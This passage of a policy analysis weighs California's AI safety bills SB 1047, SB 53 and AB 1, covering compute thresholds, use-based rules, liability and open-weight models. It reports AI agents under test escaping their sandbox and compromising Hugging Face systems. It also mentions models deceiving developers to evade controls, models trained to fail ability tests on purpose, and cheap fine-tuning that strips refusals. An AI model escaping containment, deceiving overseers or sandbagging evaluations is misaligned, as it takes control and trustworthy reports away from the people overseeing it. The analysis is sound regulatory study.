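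- No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than some other figure. A justified figure would require knowing which abilities appear at which scale, and researchers have a poor record of predicting that.
- Compute takes no account of safeguards. If two models use the same number of operations and only one receives safety training, the law treats them alike.
- The laws didn't specify how to count. They gave no rule for a model made of several expert parts that work on different inputs, or for a product that chains several models together.

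Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, accept much of this. They argue that more compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, that lower error tends to make the model more capable, and that more capable models tend to pose more risk. Because these links are loose, they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, and they cite Hooker in support.

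Supporters defend training compute as a first filter. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can't test a model's abilities until there is a model to test. Compute is also easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's code or data. A developer that cuts compute to avoid the law generally ends up with a weaker model, whereas one that wants to fail an ability test can train the model to do badly on it. Models above the threshold then go through closer testing, and the safeguards they need depend on the results. Regulators in other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it carries out a full risk assessment.

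The two papers differ most over what happens to a model above the threshold. Hooker's evidence is damaging if crossing the threshold automatically brings heavy duties, because many of those duties will fall on the wrong models. If crossing it mainly means closer testing, compute only has to be a better measure than the others available at that stage. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an autumn 2024 reply to the veto, defends thresholds on similar grounds, as the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation.

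SB 1047 relied partly on training cost and partly on ability. It required developers to test covered models and to hold one back only if an unreasonable risk remained, so the most important decision depended on what the model could do. But after the June amendments removed the exemption for models certified as safe, a developer whose model passed every test still needed yearly audits and a working shutdown procedure. Under the EU's AI Act, which sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, a company can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. SB 1047 had neither mechanism for individual models, which is a fair criticism of the bill but not of thresholds in general.

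Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to its compute, and about 14 percent in the largest general-purpose case they knew of. This part of their case is weaker now, because developers have since put far more computing into reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts that computing, along with the computing used for fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer.

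### Claude models below the line

When Newsom signed SB 53, outside analysts estimated that only a few models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Many people expected that number to rise quickly as training runs grew. But in December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 operations.

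SB 53's main duties apply to individual models. A company that has trained one model above the training-cost threshold is a "frontier developer", but it has to publish risk assessments only for its models above the threshold. So the law would not have required Anthropic to publish anything about catastrophic risk for most of the year's Claude releases.

McCandlish's statement doesn't include enough detail to show how serious the gap is. "Most" is a count of models, so a small, fast model counts as much as the company's best one. The threshold was picking out roughly the right models if the strongest Claude models were the exceptions, but it was missing the frontier if they were also below 10^26. The statement covers only released models, though an unreleased model used inside the company can also be dangerous. The seriousness of the gap also depends on whether the compute totals include reinforcement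 learning, as SB 53 requires, and on how much compute went into producing synthetic training data.

The disclosure is better evidence against the 10^26-operation threshold than against cost as a measure of danger. At the late-2026 rental prices given earlier, 10^26 operations cost between $95 million and $294 million, depending on the chip, the number format and the price index. At the top of that range, $100 million buys only 3.4 × 10^25 operations. A $100 million cost threshold alone might have covered some Claude models that SB 53 missed. SB 1047 would not have covered them, because it required a model to exceed both a cost threshold and a compute threshold.

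### The Hugging Face incident

According to a California Assembly committee analysis, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment in July 2026 and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

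"Threshold" could mean the compute line or the definition of harm. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models, and it recognizes four kinds:

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Hugging Face incident |
| --- | --- |
| Theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that causes death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | No reported harm on that scale |
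| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

California's AI law exempts evaluations designed to elicit *deception of the developer*. OpenAI's test measured how good its models were at hacking, so the exemption is narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests when it reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. A lawyer could argue that the exemption doesn't apply, but would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased. This may be why the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1, says it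 is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents were reportable, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

On the state's reading, the case did not meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so it would not have been reportable even with a compute threshold of zero. The threshold could also have excluded it only if the models involved had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and KQED's account gives no compute figure for either of the two OpenAI models it describes.

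California's November 2026 review of its AI laws fits this explanation. The official announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments. It calls for wider incident reporting, and none of its headline proposals would change the compute threshold.

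AB 1 would lower the casualty threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. That change alone would not have covered the Hugging Face incident, which caused no reported injuries. The bill would also require companies to disclose such incidents, according to Lost Coast Outpost.

The incident gives little support to the veto's argument about small models. KQED identifies one of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and the other as an unreleased, even more capable model. Both came from one of the largest developers, the kind a size threshold is meant to cover. But KQED also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed such escapes, so the known cases may not be representative.

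### Problems with any threshold and problems with cost

Most of the objection applies equally to compute thresholds. Compute is at least loosely related to a model's ability. Measuring it in dollars brings in the price of each operation, which is unrelated to ability and so adds error without adding information about danger.

| Problem | Compute threshold | Cost threshold | Ability test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
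| Better algorithms | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distillation | Yes | Yes | No |
| More computing at time of use | Yes | Yes | Only if the test allows too little |
| Specialized data | Yes | Yes | Only if the test omits the subject |
| Changes in chip prices | No | Yes | No |
| Choice of price index or contract length | No | Yes | No |
| Result unknown before training | No | Partly | Yes |
| Model can underperform on purpose | No | No | Yes |

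Training cost is a better measure of a developer's ability to pay for compliance than of a model's danger. A company that spends $100 million on a training run can afford an audit, and Heim and Koessler count the link between compute and cost as an advantage for this reason. But a law can measure a company's means directly, through its revenue, instead. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

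### A lower line, a different measure or none

The case for a threshold below 10^26 operations is fairly strong. Improvements after training can be equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, algorithms keep getting better, and one of the leading developers now releases most of its models below that threshold. Mowshowitz reports that AB 1 would lower the threshold to 10^25, matching the EU's. Wiener also wants SB 53 to cover more companies.

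A lower threshold would cover many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. At the prices used above, a training run of that size costs about $10 million to $29 million, which a well-funded startup could afford. The investor David Sacks has objected to a 10^25 threshold.

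The burden a threshold imposes depends on which duties it triggers. SB 53 currently requires a company with less than $500 million in revenue to publish basic facts about a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The company doesn't have to write a safety framework or publish risk assessments. If AB 1 keeps that division, a threshold of 10^25 would extend the heavy duties mainly to more models from companies that the law already covers. By the calculation above, even a small chance of harm would justify the light duties for everyone else.

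Hooker prefers a threshold that moves automatically, such as a fixed percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several risk measures. But if hobbyists published a thousand tiny models, a threshold set at the top 1 percent would cover ten more models, though nothing had become more dangerous. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest model to date. That would follow the frontier, but it would stop covering older models even if they remained dangerous, and a developer couldn't be sure where the threshold was unless its competitors disclosed their training runs.

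Tests of a model's abilities come closer to measuring danger, but they work poorly as the first step. Every developer would have to run them to find out whether the law applied, and by then the model would exist and someone could steal it. Ability tests also do badly on three criteria in SB 53. When the state's Department of Technology recommends updates to the law's definitions, as it must every year from 2027, it has to consider whether developers can tell before training that they are covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

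The evidence best supports a lower compute threshold that triggers light duties, with any heavier duties depending on tests of the model's abilities. The state would also need the power to designate a dangerous model below the threshold, as the European Commission can. Only designation would address Newsom's point about specialized models, and in California it would also require a definition that covers more than foundation models. Without a threshold, the same duties would apply to every developer or to none, and nothing in the record of 2025 and 2026 supports either option.

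## The one-size-fits-all objection

Even if a threshold picked out exactly the right models, lawmakers would still have to decide what the models' developers must do, and whether that should depend on how people use the models. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) complained that SB 1047 didn't consider whether a system is used in a high-risk environment, helps make critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He wrote that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions", so long as a large system performed them.

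This is slightly misleading, because SB 1047 set no standards for individual functions. Its main duties fell on whoever trained a covered model or fine-tuned one heavily enough. A business that used someone else's covered model to sort its email would have had no duties under the bill. But the model's developer would have had all the developer duties even if customers used the model only to sort email, and Newsom could fairly object to that.

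In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should adopt safety protocols before a catastrophe happens. He didn't call for a future bill to cover only AI in high-risk settings, although Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted this. SB 53, which he later signed, applies regardless of what a developer's customers do.

### Uses, risks and developers

"One size fits all" can mean that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than models, that duties should rise with risk, or that a single standard can't suit developers who work in different ways. Each complaint has a different remedy, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

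The computer scientist and investor Andrew Ng argued for regulating uses of AI. In an essay for TIME in late August 2024, he compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. A motor maker can't guarantee that nobody will build a bomb with its product, so Ng would regulate the blender rather than the motor. His examples of good AI policy were a US Senate bill against deepfake pornography and federal guidance on fake product reviews. In an earlier letter, *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng predicted that motor makers liable for every misuse would either shut down or make motors too small to be useful.

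Ng's letter credits the underlying idea to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose *AI safety is not a model property* argues that an AI system's safety depends largely on where and how people use it. A phishing email, for example, may be an ordinary message about a deadline with a link in it. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which isn't in the model's input, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails.

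Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, was more concerned that the bill's duties didn't match the evidence of risk. In a letter to Senator Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she said SB 1047 was skewed toward hypothetical catastrophes and largely ignored demonstrable problems such as discrimination and misinformation. After the veto, she said any framework should rest on empirical data and be "fit for purpose" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Newsom similarly asked whether the law should evaluate a system's "actual risks" regardless of its cost. Accepting either argument doesn't mean regulating AI by its use, since a regulator can also measure risk by testing the model.

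The complaint about differences between developers came mainly from Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who later helped lead Newsom's search for alternatives. In a commentary for Fortune that August, Li (2024) argued that the bill would especially hurt universities, the public sector and small technology companies, which were already struggling to keep up with the industry's largest companies. She also wrote that no developer can predict every use of its model.

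Li acknowledged that academic models were below the threshold in 2024, but she wanted much more public investment in them, which could push them over it. The final bill arguably left out public universities, because it defined a developer as a "person" and listed only nongovernmental organizations under that term. A private university such as Stanford would still have counted as a person.

### Recipes and laboratory work

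Suppose a developer sells access to one large model. A cooking website uses it to summarize recipes, and a software company builds it into an assistant that helps biology laboratories plan experiments. The table compares a plausible use-based rule with SB 1047.

| Party | Use-based rule | SB 1047 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer of the model | Give customers technical information | Write a safety plan before training; test for critical harm and add safeguards before release; undergo yearly audits |
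| Cooking website | Nothing, or a notice that AI wrote the summary | Nothing |
| Laboratory software company | Assess biological risks, check who its customers are and keep records | Nothing |
| Laboratory | Follow the instructions and have a qualified person review the plans | Nothing |

The use-based rule looks more sensible at first, because it does not regulate the recipes and focuses on the laboratory. It also relies on the software company, which can find out whether a customer is a real laboratory with trained staff, while the developer may see only the questions.

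But the cooking website runs on the same model. If its chatbot is just the general model with an instruction to talk about food, a persistent user may be able to get it to explain how to grow a pathogen. The website is low-risk only when people use it as intended, and someone planning an attack has no reason to do so. An attacker could also skip both products and use the developer's own chatbot.

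The model-based rule creates a problem for laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most questions in a bioweapons project would be about ordinary biology, such as how to keep cells alive. A model that refused to answer anything a bioterrorist might find useful would have to refuse all bioengineering work, so laboratories could not use it as an assistant. They also argue that much of the dangerous information is already online and that the practical work is the hard part. SB 1047 partly allowed for this by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

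A good solution would combine the two. The developer could make the model cautious by default and allow the software company wider use of its biology capabilities if the company verifies its customers. This could have counted as an appropriate safeguard under SB 1047, but the bill would not have required the software company to verify anyone, and a purely use-based rule would not have required the developer to build in the restrictions.

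Narayanan and Kapoor suggest also putting duties on whoever hosts a model. A host can review hundreds of questions from one account, and misuse is much easier to recognize from that history than from a single question.

### Where use-based rules run out

Brookings treats the choice between regulating models and regulating uses as a genuine disagreement, in an article otherwise about misrepresentations of SB 1047. Ng's motor comparison works well for most everyday harms. It works less well for the harms in SB 1047, which was concerned with models that "materially enabled" a mass-casualty attack. A motor gives a bomb maker little they couldn't get elsewhere, and it doesn't explain how to build the bomb.

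Li is right that developers cannot predict every use of a model, but this matters less when the law names a few outcomes to prevent. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill did not require developers to predict every use, only to take reasonable safeguards against specific, severe harms. A developer can test whether a model gives useful help with a nerve agent without knowing which customers might ask for it.

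Another problem is that companies that build products on a model often can't fix it. The cooking website can filter the model's inputs and outputs, but it can't retrain a model on someone else's servers, and it probably employs no weapons experts. If 500 such companies each spent $20,000 testing the same model for dangerous biological capabilities, they would spend $10 million in total to learn roughly what the developer could learn by testing it once.

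*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the Effective Altruism Forum, reasonably argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow exceptions, and they want experts to attack models in tests so that society gets early warning of new dangers. The tests in SB 1047 might have provided something close to this, but Narayanan and Kapoor want outside parties to lead the testing because a developer has little incentive to discover misuse it can't prevent.

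Some harm can also happen before a model has any customers. Thieves can steal its weights, or it can get out of a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) criticized many policy proposals for neglecting the problem of *creating* powerful AI safely. A law that applies only once a model is deployed in a high-risk setting doesn't cover this stage. SB 1047's duties began before training. According to the California Assembly, SB 53 also covers models that developers use internally, and requires developers to send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments.

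A legislature can regulate both AI models and their uses. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, told Lofgren that California usually writes separate bills for problems with particular uses, and listed nine others then before the legislature. These included bills on election deepfakes, automated decision tools and digital replicas of dead people. Newsom's veto message mentions more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days. It is hard to fault SB 1047 for leaving out harms that the state was handling in other bills.

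### How far "reasonable care" bends

The bill's defenders had a further answer, which was that its central standard already adjusted to circumstances. A developer had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and what is reasonable depends on the model. Cybersecurity had to be "appropriate in light of the risks", and the developer chose its own tests and safeguards. In deciding whether a developer had been careful enough, a court would have considered:

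- the quality of its safety plan
- how faithfully it followed the plan
- how the plan compared with those of developers of "comparably powerful models"
- how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks

A company whose model had almost no biological knowledge could therefore have done less to guard against biological weapons than one whose model had expert-level knowledge. A company that kept its model on its own servers could have relied on monitoring accounts, while one that released the weights would have needed protections that work without monitoring. To that extent, SB 1047 let duties rise with risk and allowed for different kinds of developer. It is harder to say whether any protection would have been enough for an open-weight model, and that question belongs in the discussion of liability.

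A developer whose model passed every test could use lighter safeguards, but it still had to meet all the procedural duties, including the written plan, the audits and an annual signed statement of compliance. The objection is therefore partly right about procedure but mostly wrong about the safeguards.

### Flexible or vague?

A standard that depends on circumstances is harder to follow than a fixed rule. Ng wrote that developers already found the bill's requirements "ambiguous and confusing" and would need many lawyers. In a letter published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), an industry coalition complained that reasonable care is vague when the risk is speculative. Lofgren said the standard tests needed to apply the bill didn't exist yet.

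Supporters replied that the reasonable care standard echoed existing law, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Drivers, doctors and manufacturers are already held to it. *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real, Part II* concedes that the bill left some uncertainty about compliance, but argues that AI safety has no clear-cut standards yet and that a flexible one suits the field.

The comparison with doctors is imperfect. A hospital's lawyer can look up many past medical negligence cases, but no court had ever decided how much testing a frontier model needs. Negligence cases also usually follow an injury, whereas a developer under SB 1047 would have had to judge what was reasonable before training and again before release.

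Very large harms make the standard even less certain. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed negligence as a comparison: a party should take a precaution if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm it would prevent × size of the loss.

A careful developer would spend $5 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $500 million cyberattack by 2 percentage points, because it prevents $10 million of expected damage. The developer could reasonably skip the same precaution if it cut the chance by only 0.1 points, since it would then prevent just $500,000 of expected damage.

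A pandemic that kills a million people would be a $10 trillion loss at $10 million a life, so the same precaution would be worth taking if it cut the chance of the pandemic by one in a million. Nobody can measure a difference that small. Rinehart (2024) objected along these lines in *California’s SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* that legal reasonableness gives absurd results when the possible loss is enormous. Courts don't apply Hand's formula mechanically, and a judge would probably look first at what other careful developers do. Still, a developer couldn't have known in advance how much weight a judge would give to a remote catastrophe.

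Several parts of the final bill reduced the uncertainty. The developer had to write its safety plan in objective terms, with enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. That turned a vague standard into specific commitments, though a court could still have found the plan itself too weak. The largest civil penalties applied only if a violation caused actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

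Lofgren had also objected that developers would have to "adhere" to guidance that did not exist. Wiener answered that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, had already published a detailed draft, and that waiting for complete clarity would mean never legislating. The final version of the bill only required developers to "consider" such guidance.

The complaint that the bill was vague conflicts with the complaint that it was one-size-fits-all, because more detailed rules would have given developers more certainty but fitted unusual models badly. As a compromise, the bill could have presumed that developers who followed an approved standard were careful, and let others show in their own way that they were. SB 1047 had no such presumption and called the four considerations above "relevant but not conclusive", so even an excellent plan didn't guarantee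 compliance. That was a weakness, but it was easier to fix than the choice between regulating models and regulating uses.

### The European Union regulates both

The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches. The European Commission describes a scale of risk for uses. The Act bans a few outright, such as social scoring, and places strict duties on high-risk ones. Some others require only transparency, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot, and most have no additional duties. A system's class depends on its intended purpose. AI that screens job applicants, for example, is high-risk. Its provider must assess it before sale, register it in an EU database and manage its quality. The employer using it must follow the instructions and assign someone to oversee it.

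Under separate rules, developers of general-purpose models must document their models and give information to the companies that build on them. Models above the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP are presumed to pose "systemic risk", so their developers must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft.

Under this law, the cooking website would have few or no duties. The laboratory assistant probably wouldn't be high-risk either, because scientific research isn't one of the eight areas on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which include employment, education, credit and policing. The assistant could still qualify if it were part of a regulated product such as a medical device. The rules for general-purpose models cover help with biological weapons instead, and the Commission lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as an example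 of systemic risk. So even a law built largely around uses relies on model-based duties to address the harms that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

The Act is less clear about harm before release. The Commission says research and development before a system or model reaches the market is exempt. But activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, which reproduces the Act's text, includes risks from "development" among those that developers of systemic-risk models must assess. The duties that apply fully to a model on sale may therefore not apply to one that a company never releases.

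The EU also offers a presumption of compliance, which SB 1047 lacked. A company that builds a high-risk system according to official European standards is presumed to comply. Developers of general-purpose models can sign a voluntary code of practice, which gives them more legal certainty, or show compliance by other means. The presumption for high-risk systems depends on finished standards, and the European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline for writing them.

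Lawmakers then postponed the high-risk rules. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). National Law Review gives the new dates for high-risk systems and reports that the rules for general-purpose models were not delayed. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists 2 December 2026 as the start date for the newly added bans. The position in December 2026 is:

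| Part of the AI Act | When it applies |
| --- | --- |
| Original banned uses | Since 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models, including systemic-risk duties | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Bans added by the Omnibus | Since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in the eight listed areas | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |

The developer of a very large model already has safety duties in the EU, while a company selling AI to screen job applicants has another year before the high-risk rules apply. Sorting AI by use has not given European companies clear rules any sooner, because officials still have to work out what "safe" means for hiring software, medical devices and every other use on the high-risk list. The delay doesn't show that regulating uses is a mistake, and the high-risk rules address discrimination and other harms that SB 1047 never covered.

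## Liability, shutdown duties and open-weight models

Much of the opposition to SB 1047 concerned the duties of developers whose models were covered. Opponents objected most to three: being able to shut the model down, keeping it from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and answering to the attorney general in court. A company can at least see how to meet these duties if it keeps the model on its own servers, but it gives up most of its control over the model once it publishes the weights.

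### The shutdown duty

The California Legislature's final bill would have required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training began. A full shutdown meant stopping the training run, the model and all its derivatives, so long as the developer controlled them. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, since a power company might depend on the model by then.

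Opponents called the shutdown requirement a "kill switch", and Fei-Fei Li said it would destroy open-source AI because developers can't control a model after releasing it. They had some reason to worry, because the April draft defined a shutdown as covering every copy in the custody or control of "a person", without specifying which person. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection limited the duty to derivatives that the developer controlled. It assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch", because the original developer could build the shutdown capability into its own hardware.

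But the June text still listed "a covered model" without the same limit. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) is therefore tentative about calling Li's claim a misrepresentation. In August the drafters added the limit, which made the kill-switch objection wrong about downloaded copies.

Cloud companies would still have had to be able to cut off very large customers, even those that were only running models. A large business running a downloaded model on rented chips could therefore have lost access to the chips without any involvement from the model's original developer.

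### Unreasonable risk and the attorney general

The duty to guard against critical harm was broader than the shutdown duty. A developer could not release a covered model, or use it for anything beyond training, testing and legal compliance, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". This wording had no exception for derivatives the developer did not control.

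The developer's tests would also have had to account for changes that other people might make to the model after training, which the bill defined to include "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse".

The word "materially" limited this duty. In Calvin's example, a malicious actor modifies a safe model but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. The original developer would not have been liable, because access to its model made no real difference.

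If a developer broke these rules, the attorney general could sue. Civil penalties were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the caps were $20 million and $60 million. Damages could have been far higher, since a cyberattack that counted as a critical harm could easily cause $500 million of damage. The attorney general could also ask for punitive damages, court orders and legal fees.

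The bill would have voided any contract that shifted liability to people in exchange for access to a model, so an open-weight license that made downloaders responsible for everything would not have protected the developer from liability to the state. The bill would also have let courts disregard a corporate structure that a company had set up to avoid liability.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, thought this explained much of the backlash. Gandhi said in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* that "liability is alien to tech" and that the bill would hold AI companies to the standards that apply to almost all other products.

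### The open-weight objection

The clearest version of the objection is in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, written in July 2024. Meta had just released Llama 3.1 405B, then the most powerful open-weight model. Meta trained it with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the bill's threshold, so the bill would not have covered it. But a successor could easily have crossed the line, and the argument about that successor runs as follows:

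1. Meta trains the model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or bomb-making, then publishes the weights.
2. Anyone can download them, and Meta can't recall the copies or see what people do with them.
3. Someone fine-tunes a copy so that it no longer refuses. According to Brookings, this took 45 minutes and less than $2.50 with the leading open models of 2024.
4. Meta's duties extend to derivatives, so Meta may have to answer for the altered copy.
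5. Meta's lawyers can't be sure that a court would find the risk reasonable, and they advise against publishing the weights.

The early steps of the objection are hard to dispute, but the last is weak because the bill prohibited only *unreasonable* risk. A model that can't do much damage even without its safeguards would have been safe to publish. The objection is stronger for models that are dangerous without their safeguards, and Understanding AI predicted that the bill could split the market into strong proprietary models and much weaker open ones.

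The article also discusses whether Meta could have defended a release by pointing to its benefits. A model that helps criminals break into computer systems may help defenders even more. Negligence law generally weighs an activity's usefulness against its risks, so Meta would have had an argument, though an untested one.

### One cheap copy and one expensive copy

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing to train a model, at a price of $1 per 10^18 operations, and then publishes the weights. The model is covered, and two groups download it.

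Suppose a criminal group spends $50,000 fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals, then uses it to attack a power grid, causing $600 million in damage. The group has committed serious crimes, but SB 1047 gives it no duties because it spent far less than the bill's $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. The attorney general can sue the original developer, but must show that the developer broke the bill's rules and that the violation caused the damage.

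The case would probably depend on the developer's testing. If the developer had removed the safeguards itself and found that the model was little help to a competent hacker, it would have a good defense. If it had never run that test, or had found a serious hacking ability and published the weights anyway, it could face a penalty of up to $20 million and a claim for the $600 million.

As described earlier, the definition of a derivative, read literally, leaves out cheaply fine-tuned copies. This drafting slip would help the developer less than it seems, because the weights it published were themselves a covered model, and the attorney general could argue that those weights materially enabled the attack.

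The other downloader, a company, spends $40 million on fine-tuning and uses 4 × 10^25 operations. Both figures exceed the fine-tuning thresholds, so the company becomes the developer of a new covered model. It needs its own safety plan, tests and audits, and it is the obvious defendant if the new model causes a disaster.

Even then, the original developer still had some responsibility. Its safety plan had to address the chance that someone would use its model to create another covered model that could cause critical harm. If the developer had ignored that possibility, the attorney general might have sued both companies.

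Responsibility would have shifted from the original developer only if another company spent at least $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, though people often described the $10 million alone as the threshold. If a company had spent $20 million on 2 × 10^25 operations, the original developer would have remained responsible for the result.

This left the developer responsible for a very wide range of changes. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that a developer would have to guarantee its model's safety even after fine-tuning that used nearly a third of the original training compute, and wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible."

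Senator Wiener gave a more reassuring account in September. He said developers would not be responsible if someone altered an open-source model so much that it effectively became a different one, according to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024). His account fits the $40 million case. But removing a model's safeguards, the kind of change that worried open-weight developers most, can cost about $2.50, far less than $10 million.

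### Meta, open-source groups and academics

In June 2024 Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote to Wiener that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and required companies to meet standards that didn't exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The European Audiovisual Observatory also quotes Sherman's claim that the bill would make AI *less* safe. Supporters of open models often argue this on the grounds that outsiders can inspect published weights and find problems the developer missed.

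Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) made a similar case in a letter to Wiener on 8 August, writing that the maker of a word processor can't guarantee that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note. They thought it unreasonable to expect the makers of general-purpose models to control their users, and warned that trying to do so would damage users' privacy. They objected in particular to the requirement for developers to identify tests that would give reasonable assurance about derivatives. They wanted responsibility divided according to what each party could do to prevent harm. They liked the bill's plan for a public computing cluster.

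Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote in a letter that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. It also claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", which Brookings treats as a misreading. Brookings's reading seems a little harsh, because the letter predates the $10 million floor for fine-tuning.

Some academics overstated what the bill required. A group of Caltech researchers said developers would need a level of certainty that was "virtually impossible" to reach, but the text at the time asked for "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

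Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and cofounder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese developers took the lead in open-weight models anyway. This shows that American developers could fall behind without the bill, though the bill might still have done harm.

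Wiener insisted that he supported open source and did not want to shut it down. Other supporters accepted that the bill might stop some releases. Mowshowitz told Understanding AI, "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped." According to Brookings, the bill would have discouraged open releases only to the extent that it demanded more than existing negligence law.

In response to comparisons between AI and everyday tools, Anthropic argued that AI is different because developers can train a model to refuse. Nobody blames a laptop manufacturer when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. Anthropic's argument is a good one for a model behind a company's own interface but a poor one for open weights, since a user can undo the refusals for a few dollars. For a published model, keeping dangerous knowledge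 out of the training data is probably the more durable protection.

The open-weight objection to SB 1047 was partly right. The bill would have made it legally risky to publish the weights of a large model with dangerous abilities, as its supporters intended. But it did not ban open-weight models, and most of them would have been far too small for it to cover. The bill's main fault was that it gave careful developers no clear way to know in advance that a release was lawful.

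### The August 2024 amendments

Critics also said that the California bill could put programmers in prison. The startup investor Y Combinator circulated a letter, signed by more than 130 startup founders, warning that developers could go "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The claim arose because the bill had required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires a person to state something they know to be false, so an honest mistake about a model's safety would not have qualified.

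Wiener removed the perjury provision anyway, along with much else, when the bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 15 August. The main changes were:

| Subject | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State agency | A new Frontier Model Division | No new division; the existing Government Operations Agency takes over its main tasks |
| False statements | Criminal perjury | Civil liability |
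| Suits before harm | Civil penalties possible for violations that had harmed nobody | Civil penalties only after harm or during an imminent threat; court orders still possible earlier |
| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Link between model and harm | "Caused or enabled" | "Caused or materially enabled" |
| Deletion or shutdown by court order | Named in the bill | No longer named, though a court may order other relief it considers appropriate |
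| Safety plans | Developer sends them to the division | Developer publishes them, with redactions |
| Specific tests | Developer describes them before training | Developer records them before release |

Brookings says that after these changes the attorney general could sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent, but the final text was broader. It allowed civil penalties for any violation that injured a person or damaged property, even if the harm was far short of catastrophic. The bill set no harm requirement for seeking a court order. Calvin notes, however, that California courts grant such orders only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury, so a suit over missing paperwork would probably have failed.

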